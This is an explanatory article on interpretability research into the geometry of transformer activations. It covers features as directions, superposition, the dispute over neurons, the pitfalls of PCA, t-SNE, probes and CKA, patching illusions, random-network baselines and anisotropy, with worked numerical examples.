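# The geometry of activations in transformer language models: clusters, subspaces and trajectories

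## What is an activation space, and what does it mean for it to have a shape?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, neural networks that turn each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one piece of text at one layer is an activation. Just as three numbers specify a point in ordinary space, the several thousand numbers in an activation specify a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which researchers call the activation space.

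An activation is a single point, so only a collection of activations can have a shape. For example, the activations for a thousand weekday names in news articles form a cloud of points, which may separate into clusters, lie along a line or bend into a ring. Researchers look for such arrangements, try to explain why training produces them, and test whether the model's predictions depend on them.

### From a sentence to a grid of points

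Given the fragment "The cat sat on the", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words and word-pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Here each word is one token. For each token, the model looks up an initial vector (an ordered list of numbers) in a table learned in training. At this stage, "cat" gets the same vector from the table whatever the surrounding text.

The layers add context to each token's vector, and each layer has two parts. The first, attention, computes a weight for each earlier token and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, so the vector for "sat" can encode that a cat did the sitting. The second, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, passes each token's vector separately through many simple units called neurons. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the old one instead of overwriting it. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer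 Circuits* (2021) introduced this view of the transformer, in which each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector for the last token, "the", with a learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. It scores each vocabulary token by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the products. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, and "mat" or "floor" should be much more probable than "Tuesday".

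*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) writes an activation as *h* with two labels, one for the layer and one for the token. The two labels give two ways to join activations into a path. Five tokens in a model of 32 layers make a grid of 5 × 33 = 165 activations, counting the initial vectors as layer 0. If one of the tokens is "cat", its 33 activations, taken in layer order, form a path across layers. The five activations at layer 20, taken in text order, form a path along the text.

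Studies use the word "trajectory" both for a token's path across layers and for the path along the text at a single layer. Each step across layers is exactly the vector that a layer added, so neighbouring points are sums of mostly the same vectors. By contrast, the model does not build the layer-20 vector for "sat" by adding something to the layer-20 vector for "cat"; attention in the earlier layers is the only link between them. The architecture therefore partly explains why a path across layers is gradual, but a gradual path along the text needs some other explanation.

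### Distance, direction and projection

We can define the terms using a tiny model with three-dimensional activations. Suppose three of them are a = (1, 2, 2), b = (2, 4, 4) and c = (2, 1, −2). By Pythagoras, the length of a is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3. The distance between two points is the length of their difference. For a and c, the difference is c − a = (1, −1, −4), so the distance is √18, or about 4.24.

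Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors from the zero point, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle, or "orthogonal") to −1 (opposite directions). For a and c, the sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so they are orthogonal. For a and b, the cosine is 1 because b is twice a, even though the points are 3 apart.

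A direction is a line through the space along which some property may vary. Projecting a point onto it gives the point's position on that line. Along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), a is at 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8, b at 5.6 and c at −1. A subspace is a flat part of the space with fewer dimensions, such as the plane of the first two coordinates. Projecting onto that plane drops the third coordinate.

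| Pair | Distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after projection onto the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 3.00 | 1 | 2.24 |
| a and c | 4.24 | 0 | 1.41 |
| b and c | 6.71 | 0 | 3.00 |

The projection changes which points are neighbours. Point a is closer to b than to c in the full space, but closer to c on the plane. Most two-dimensional plots of activations are projections of this kind, from thousands of dimensions instead of three.

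Rotating the axes by a quarter-turn about the third one changes a to (−2, 1, 2) and c to (−1, 2, −2). The distance between them is still √18 and their cosine is still 0, because a rotation moves all the points together. Shape here means whatever a rotation leaves unchanged. Stretching can change both measurements. If we double the third coordinate of the original points, the distance between a and c grows to 8.12 and their cosine falls to −0.57, but points that lie on a common line or plane still do.

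Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify geometric claims by which transformations of the space leave them true. The claim that some activations fill a two-dimensional subspace remains true under any invertible linear transformation. Claims about angles remain true under rotation and uniform rescaling, while claims about absolute distances remain true under rotation but not rescaling. This matters because the same model can be expressed in different coordinate systems. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that transforming a model's word vectors and applying the inverse transformation to the weights that follow produces an identical model.

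How freely one can change the coordinates without changing the model's output depends on where one measures. Inside attention, the model compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others, and an opposite stretch of the keys can cancel a stretch of the queries, leaving every output the same. Yao and colleagues therefore conclude that the angle between two query vectors depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Stretching the queries and keys this way doesn't affect the residual stream. Mackey and colleagues argue that ordinary length and the zero point matter there, because the model rescales each vector by its length before reading from it. The individual axes of the residual stream are also less arbitrary than theory suggests. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that they differ from random directions in trained models, and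 provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts its steps separately for each coordinate.

### Features as directions

Most research on activations starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores each feature of its input as a direction. A feature is any property a researcher might want to find, such as "is about France" or "is plural". Elhage and colleagues describe an activation as a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. Mackey and colleagues give the example of "Paris", which might be the sum of "France", "capital cities" and "art", with nothing from "baseball". This also explains why activations form clusters. Different cats share high values on "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it, so their activations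 are close together.

The idea goes back to word vectors from before the transformer, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to "queen". How well such arithmetic works depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on one set of analogies and less than 30% on a larger one.

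A model can store a feature along one direction and read it back along another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), which are far from orthogonal. Reading "cat" by projecting onto (1, 0) also picks up "happy". Taking the dot product with (1, −1) instead gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The reading direction for each feature has to be orthogonal to the storage direction of every other feature.

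In a space of *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another, and a model presumably needs many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model represents features with directions that are only nearly at right angles, and the number of these can grow exponentially with *d*. This causes interference, because one active feature makes others look slightly active. The interference stays low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

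Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones an axis each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. They thought it very unclear what carries over from these small networks to real ones. Garg and colleagues have since proved that if at most *k* of *m* features are active at once, on the order of *k*² log *m* dimensions are enough to read each feature approximately along its own direction. Non-linear reading needs fewer dimensions, about *k* log(*m*/*k*).

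Real models may not store everything this way. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The circles found for weekdays and months count against the strong version. Hardly any result could refute the weak version, and Lee and colleagues argue that a claim is testable only when it specifies a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset.

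In November 2026, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) made a sharper criticism. Hewitt trained a single vector that produced four different behaviours when added to a model's activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each produced one behaviour, but their sum produced an unrelated third. On the simple picture, more of a direction should mean more of the same feature, and a sum should mean both features together. Defenders can reply that Hewitt searched for these vectors by optimisation and that a model may never form them by itself. Hewitt anticipates this reply and sees no principled sense in which the usual vectors, such as differences between averages, are more natural. Some directions may still behave linearly, but the experiments make it unsafe to assume this about a direction that nobody has tested.

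### The dispute over neurons

Inside an MLP the axes do mean something, since each axis is one neuron. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Early studies found that many neurons each fire on several unrelated things, and superposition became the standard explanation. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

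In October and November 2026 several groups questioned that move. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, counted separately) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says the figure depends on the threshold for counting weak firings. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron firings at each step in a related model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons mix concepts.

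Part of the disagreement is about whether to look only at what activates a neuron or also at what it adds. Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

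In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number of them. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Neurons may well be more readable than researchers believed in 2022, but a prediction that uses a quarter of a million of them still has no short description. The residual stream, where most of the known shapes lie, also has no neurons of its own.

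### Present, decodable, used

Researchers can make three kinds of claims about the geometry of activations. The first is that the activations have a shape, meaning that the points are arranged in a way that would not arise by chance. The second is that information can be decoded from the shape, which researchers usually test with a probe, a simple predictor trained to read a property from activations. The third is that the model uses the shape. Testing this requires an intervention, in which researchers change an activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes as predicted.

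A probe for parts of speech may instead be picking up word frequency, which correlates with them, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. Even if a probe reads the right property, later layers may never use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three internal units, which hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit. A probe reads *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, but deleting that unit doesn't change the output.

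Something similar can happen in trained networks. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The residual stream encoded nesting depth, the number of brackets open at each point, in a low-dimensional subspace. On harder versions of the task, a probe's estimates of depth correlated with the true values at about 0.67. Yet removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy. The models instead needed a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to its partner. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by almost 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a random link.

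So a probe can read the shape, but the models can make their predictions without it. However, further interventions on the queries and keys showed that the residual-stream directions do help compute where the second layer attends. These models also have only two layers, with one attention unit in each, and the task rewards finding one matching token.

In larger models, the difference between information a probe can decode and information the model uses can be a matter of degree. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split the direction of a truth probe into features. The probe was for Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. Only about 12% of the features that weighed most in the probe were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this overlap flipped between 13 and 27% of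 answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

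## How is shape measured, and how can the measurement mislead?

Recording the activations for 1,000 occurrences of weekday names at one layer of a model with 4,096 dimensions produces a table of about four million numbers. To find a shape in it, a researcher has to reduce it to a picture, a score or a prediction that an intervention can test. Every standard tool for this also returns a result when the data have no shape worth reporting, so a result means little until the researcher knows what the same tool returns on data without that structure.

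### PCA and the curves of a random walk

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which a cloud of points is widest. It first subtracts the centroid from every point to centre the cloud on zero. The first principal component is the direction along which the projected points have the greatest variance, or average squared distance from zero. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the second as the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. In practice, a computer finds all the components at once as the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together.

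Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions only by variance. If the variances along three components are 4, 1 and 1, the first component explains 4/6 of the total, or 67%, and a plot of the first two shows 83%. A model may rely on a property represented along a low-variance direction, and a plot of the first two components will leave it out.

A less obvious problem arises when PCA is applied to a random walk, a path in which each position is the previous position plus a random step. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyzes the case where the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps. Any two steps are then almost exactly at right angles. If each step has length 1, the dot product of the positions after *s* steps and after *t* steps is approximately the number of steps they share, which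 is the smaller of *s* and *t*. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same table of dot products, and the PCA projection depends only on this table.

The components of that table are cosine waves. After *t* of *n* steps, the position along the *k*-th component is proportional to cos(π*kt*/*n*)/*k*. The component explains 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The first component runs from one end to the other, while the second goes down and back up once. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. Other pairs give more elaborate loops, known as Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

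So a smooth arc that captures three-quarters of the variance may come from a process with no preferred direction. The pattern also largely persists when the process changes. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that adding a steady drift makes the first component follow the drift but leaves the others as before, and that adding momentum, where each step partly continues the last, makes no difference in a long enough walk.

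That work studied the weights of image-recognition networks during training, but a token's path across layers has the same form, since each layer adds a vector to a running total. If the added vectors were unrelated and of similar length, a PCA plot of the path would show the same parabola. Real layers do not add random vectors, so the true path may be quite different from a random walk, but a smooth arc in the plot is not evidence that it is.

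Ordered data can produce similar waves without any path. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes these "phantom oscillations", a term from the 2023 paper by Shinn that Dyer and Kording commented on. They can arise from noise, from small misalignments between observations, or from data that change smoothly with time or position. If the activations for 1951 and 1952 are similar, and those for 1951 and 1990 less so, PCA may place the years along a curve for that reason alone. The artefact is recognisable because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The network in *From Neurons to Neutrons* learned to predict properties of atomic nuclei, and its vectors for the number of protons were split between even and odd numbers. Smoothness cannot easily explain this split, because it separates immediate neighbours.

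Independent evidence can also give a reason to trust a curve. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used PCA to plot how the outputs of small transformers changed during training. Several paths turned towards one general solution and then away from it. The researchers knew that random walks also have turning points, and they trusted theirs only because they coincided with the moments when the models performed best on unfamiliar problems. They also found that sampling the training steps evenly gave rather different curves from sampling the early steps more densely, so the measured shape depends partly on which points are recorded.

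### t-SNE and UMAP

Groups that are separate in the full space can overlap in a PCA plot, because the plot is a flat projection. t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) instead places the points freely on the page and tries to keep neighbours together. For each point *i*, it converts the distance *d* to every other point *j* into a probability:

p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

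The algorithm sets the width σᵢ separately for each point so that the probabilities cover roughly the same number of neighbours everywhere. The user chooses this number, called the perplexity. The algorithm then averages p(j|i) with p(i|j), computes similar closeness values for the points on the page, and moves those points until the two sets of values match as closely as possible. Because σᵢ is larger in sparse regions, a loose group and a tight group can end up the same size on the page. The probabilities are near zero for both far and very far points, so the distances between groups on the page carry little information.

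The apparent gaps are no more reliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measured separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its group and *b* its average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The point's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they are barely separated.

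Bergam and colleagues' proof starts from the formula above. Adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance multiplies each term by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), and this factor cancels. For example, if members of the same group are 1 apart and members of two different groups are 2 apart, the silhouette score is 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance gives distances of 10.05 within groups and 10.20 between them. The score falls to about 0.015, but the two datasets have exactly the same t-SNE plots. In general, they proved that any clustered dataset has "impostors" with identical plots and arbitrarily weak separation. The impostors keep the order of the distances, so a plot can correctly show which points are nearest to each other without showing how much nearer they are.

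If all the points are almost equally far apart, as they often are in high-dimensional data, changing the squared distances by about 1% can produce a completely different plot. In such data, a single extra point can also distort the plot badly. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one at the overall centroid. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the plot.

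A related test used activations from RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer language model, which turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 such disruptive points halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 outliers left the topics looking as well separated as before, because t-SNE placed the outliers in the existing groups. PCA showed the opposite pattern in these experiments, since it keeps distant outliers distant.

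t-SNE plots can still be informative. Earlier theorems show that round, well-separated groups appear as separate groups in the plot, and ignoring a constant added to all the distances may help to filter out noise. A visible gap is a reason to measure the separation in the full space. UMAP, the main alternative, links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the points so that linked ones attract and others repel. In a shorter series of tests, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP also produced nearly the same plot for a real dataset and its impostor. It was as unstable as t-SNE when all distances were nearly equal, but adding a single point disturbed it less.

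### k-means and the number of clusters

Clustering algorithms assign the points to groups without a picture. The best known is k-means. The user chooses the number of clusters, *k*, and the algorithm picks *k* starting centroids. It assigns each point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum of squared distances from points to their centroids. The result can depend on the starting centroids.

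k-means always returns *k* clusters. Given the evenly spaced numbers 1 to 6 and *k* = 2, it returns {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, although there is no gap between 3 and 4. On a ring of weekday activations it would cut the ring into arcs.

Researchers cannot choose *k* simply by minimising the sum of squares, because the sum generally falls as *k* grows. For the six numbers, it falls from 17.5 with one cluster to 4 with two, 1.5 with three and 0 with six. Researchers therefore look for an "elbow", the value after which the improvement slows, or choose the *k* with the highest silhouette score. Here the score is 0.51 for two clusters and 0.42 for three. Both methods would favour two clusters even though the numbers are evenly spaced, and 0.51 can look like a good score because the maximum is 1. A fairer test is to run the same algorithm on artificial points with the same overall spread but no groups,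 and check whether the real data score higher.

### Probes and control tasks

A linear probe predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. To train one to distinguish nouns from verbs, a researcher labels several thousand activations and adjusts the weights until the sum is high for nouns and low for verbs. The researcher then has to measure accuracy on activations left out of training, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can generally fit any labelling of 1,000 points perfectly, even a random one.

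Testing a probe on held-out activations can mislead if the same words occur in the training and test sets. A probe that has learned which activations belong to "cat" can label new occurrences of "cat" correctly without having found anything that nouns share. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task to measure this. Each word gets a random label that is the same at every occurrence, so "cat" might always be in category 17. Since these labels have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

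"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" reports that small neural networks used as probes on activations from ELMo, a language model that preceded transformer-based ones, did almost as well on random labels as on parts of speech. Linear probes were about as accurate on parts of speech and had much higher selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones. This is one reason researchers prefer them. Selectivity describes the probe, so it does not establish that the language model learned the property in training. Comparing the model with an untrained one is a better test of that. Testing the probe only on words absent from its training data is a further check on memorisation.

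### Comparing whole geometries

Researchers cannot simply subtract one model's activations from another's, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions and their coordinates have no natural correspondence. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances instead. Researchers give both models the same inputs, compute the distance between every pair of activations within each model, and correlate the two lists of distances. The three example points in the previous section had distances of 3.00, 4.24 and 6.71. If the corresponding distances in another model are 10, 20 and 21, their order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1.

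With three distances, a random ordering would match perfectly one time in six. More inputs make a chance match less likely, but the distances are not independent, because moving one point changes all the distances to it. The proper test shuffles the input labels in one of the models and recomputes the correlation many times. Even a significant correlation may reflect something simple, for example that both models place long sentences far from short ones.

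Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses dot products in place of distances. Let *X* and *Y* be the two tables of activations, with one row per input and the centroid subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either cloud leaves it unchanged.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) squares the variance along each direction, so the widest directions get most of the weight. If two models share one direction with variance 10, and each also has ten directions of its own with variance 1, half of the variance in each model is unrelated to the other model, but their CKA is 100/110, or 0.91. Small samples also inflate the score. For 100 inputs in 4,096 dimensions, two clouds of pure noise score about 0.98, because the points in each cloud are all nearly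 the same distance apart. Corrected versions of the formula remove most of the inflation from small samples.

### Counting dimensions

A model's activation space may have 4,096 dimensions while its activations mostly vary along far fewer. The participation ratio estimates this smaller number from the PCA variances. It is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 6²/(16 + 1 + 1) = 2, and three equal variances give 3.

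TwoNN estimates the dimension *d* of a set of points using only the distances *r*₁ and *r*₂ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly around it in *d* dimensions, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂. A ball with a radius *m* times smaller has *m*ᵈ times less volume, so the probability that *r*₂/*r*₁ exceeds *m* is 1/*m*ᵈ. Half of the ratios should therefore be above 2 on a curve, where *d* = 1, but above only 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimate of *d* is the number of points divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their ratios.

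The two methods answer different questions, and the table gives the value that each would ideally return.

| Data | Participation ratio | TwoNN |
|---|---|---|
| Points spread evenly around a circle | 2 | 1 |
| A solid cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 | 2 | 3 |
| A solid cloud with one variance of 100 and fifty of 1 | 2.2 | 51 |

The circle spans a two-dimensional plane, but one coordinate, the angle, is enough to locate a point on it. In the last row, one wide direction dominates the participation ratio, so the fifty others barely affect it. The participation ratio is also misleading for the random walk. Putting the variances derived by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein into the formula gives exactly 2.5, even when the walk explores many thousands of dimensions.

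TwoNN is sensitive to noise because it uses only the smallest distances. If the points around a ring have a little random jitter in every direction, collecting more of them eventually brings nearest neighbours closer together than the size of the jitter. The estimate then rises from 1 towards the dimension of the noise. Repeated points also cause problems because *r*₁ is zero when two activations are identical. This happens at layer 0 for every repeated token in a model that doesn't add position to its initial vectors. The method also tends to underestimate very high dimensions unless there are a great many points.

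### Interventions and what they can establish

The simplest intervention, ablation, removes something from an activation while the model runs. It can set the whole activation to zero, or to its average over many inputs if the activation is never zero in normal runs. It can also remove a single direction *u* of length 1 by subtracting the projection of the activation *h* onto *u*: *h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*. In the earlier example, *h* = (1, 2, 2) and *u* = (0, 0.6, 0.8), so *h* · *u* = 2.8 and the result is (1, 0.32, −0.24), which is at right angles to *u*.

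If an ablation changes the output, the cause may be the missing information or just that the resulting activation is unfamiliar to the model. If the output does not change, the model may have another copy of the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two units *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either unit alone has no effect because the other still holds a copy of *X*. "Only *A* matters", "only *B* matters" and "both matter" all explain the output equally well, and preferring the simplest explanation does not decide between *A* and *B*.

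Activation patching can settle this case. The researcher replaces a value with the one from a run on another input, instead of deleting it. When *X* = 0, setting either *A* or *B* to 1, its value for the other input, changes the output to 1, so both units feed the output. In a language model, one might run "The capital of Italy is", save the activation for "Italy" at layer 10, and copy it into the run on "The capital of France is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carried enough information to determine the answer. Results can depend on the prompts and the measure of success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points out that spare pathways in a large network may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which replacements will reveal them.

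Steering adds a vector, often the difference between two centroids, and increases its strength until the behaviour changes. For example, adding the difference between the centroids of polite and rude texts may make the output more polite. This shows that the vector affects later layers, but not that the model produces the same vector by itself when it writes politely. Hewitt's optimised vectors, described in the previous section, are a reason not to assume that it does.

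Distributed alignment search, developed by Geiger and colleagues, looks for the right subspace automatically. The researcher starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate result, for instance that a model adding three numbers first computes the sum of two of them. The algorithm then learns a rotation of the activation space so that swapping the first few rotated coordinates between two runs changes the output as if the runs had exchanged that sum. The score is the share of swaps, on new pairs of inputs, that produce the predicted output. Because the algorithm searches so many subspaces, it may find one that works for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

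Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, identified one way that patching a subspace can mislead. In a simple example, an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 or 1 depending on some feature of the input, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second controls the output, but is 0 on every normal input. The model therefore doesn't use the feature in either coordinate. Suppose the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) is taken from an input at (1, 0) and patched into a run at (−1, 0). This raises both coordinates by 1, which moves the point to (0, 1). The output changes because the patch has used the feature's variation in the first coordinate to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

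Makelov and colleagues reported real cases in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, including one where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They check for this problem by removing the part of the patched direction that later layers cannot read. In the example, this leaves the direction (0, 1). Both inputs have the value 0 along that direction, so patching does nothing.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion also covers explanations most researchers would consider natural and desirable, so the check can reject good results. They attributed the cases in GPT-2 to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the subspaces. The disagreement is partly about what a successful patch should show. A dormant direction that changes the output may be good enough for controlling a model, but it does not show that the model computes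 with a shape, because the patched point lies where ordinary activations never go. Checking whether patched activations resemble ordinary ones is therefore useful whichever side is right about the definition.

### What random networks score

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it provides a baseline for most of these tools. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies of these models with randomised weights. They sampled 100 learned directions from each autoencoder. For each direction, a large language model wrote an explanation based on texts that activated it, then used that explanation to predict which tokens in other examples activated the direction.

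In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. They differed more in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. Scores were near chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a fresh random vector. This suggests that the apparent meaning comes from the tokens' fixed initial vectors. Even in a fully random network, "trainers" starts with the same vector every time it occurs, and random layers preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to find a direction for "trainers". The explanation "the word trainers" is then correct, although the network has learned nothing about the word.

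Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random networks when they measured how widely each direction's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, and a direction at layer 8 of the largest model responded to phrases about economic development. In random networks the directions mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers conclude only that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation, not that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

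*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns such comparisons into a general statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper reproduces the effect with BERT, a 2018 transformer, after randomising all its weights. Across 300 film reviews, several principal components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold. About one test in twenty passes that threshold by chance, so checking every component at every layer is bound to produce some spurious correlations. A standard correction for multiple tests removes them.

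Other false findings remain after that correction because the effect is real but does not come from training. For these, the proposed test runs the whole analysis on *B* randomised versions of the network and counts how many score at least as high as the trained one. The p-value is that count plus 1, divided by *B* + 1. If 3 of 100 random networks score at least as high, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, so even that few can be enough for a result below 0.05.

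The paper applies the test to three linear probes, each with 100 randomised networks:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT. The later layers did show a rising trend.
- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The initial token vectors already contain much of this information, and it survives a pass through random layers.
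- For the latitude and longitude of place names in Pythia-160m, the initial vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones.

The sentiment comparison measures how much training added to information that was already in the words. The probes were given an average over all the tokens in a review, and individual words such as "awful" predict sentiment fairly well, so the layers could add little. The result does not mean that BERT's activations contain no information about sentiment.

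The right baseline depends on the claim. Keeping the trained token vectors and randomising only the layers, as in the place-name test, isolates what the layers contribute. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe has found any relation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained networks, which can show when in training a structure appears, and random rotations of the activations. A rotation can test whether individual coordinates have a special role, but it cannot show that a cluster or ring is spurious, because it preserves every distance and angle. A random walk with the same number of steps is the more demanding baseline for a smooth curve.

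## What does the whole cloud of activations look like?

Before looking for a concept in a set of activations, researchers need to know how the activations of arbitrary words are arranged. The activations of unrelated words typically have cosine similarities much further from zero than random directions do. In 768 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity typically within about 0.04 of zero.

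### The narrow cone

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, computed the average cosine between the activations of randomly chosen words at each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer, layer 12. A cosine of 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees, and 0.99 is about 8 degrees. Researchers call this uneven spread of directions anisotropy, and usually picture the activations as crowded into a narrow cone that starts at the origin.

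Because of the cone, a cosine between two activations has to be compared with the average for unrelated words at the same layer. If occurrences of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and unrelated words average 0.99, the occurrences of "dog" are less alike than words picked at random, even though 0.95 on its own would suggest that context hardly affects the word. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's average for random words. After this correction, occurrences of the same word became less similar with depth in all three models, and almost no similarity remained in GPT-2's last layer.

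Nearly all the layers that add context were more anisotropic than the input layer, so Ethayarajh suggested that the cone might be inherent to adding context, or at least a by-product of it. But a cone can also arise in a simpler way.

### One large coordinate

The vectors a = (1, 2, 2) and c = (2, 1, −2) from the first section are at right angles. If a, c and their opposites −a and −c are all given a fourth coordinate of 30, the dot product of a and c rises from 0 to 900 and both lengths rise from 3 to √909, so their cosine rises from 0 to 900/909, or about 0.99. The cosine between a and −a rises from −1 to about 0.98. The mean of the four new vectors is (0, 0, 0, 30), and subtracting it restores the original cosines exactly.

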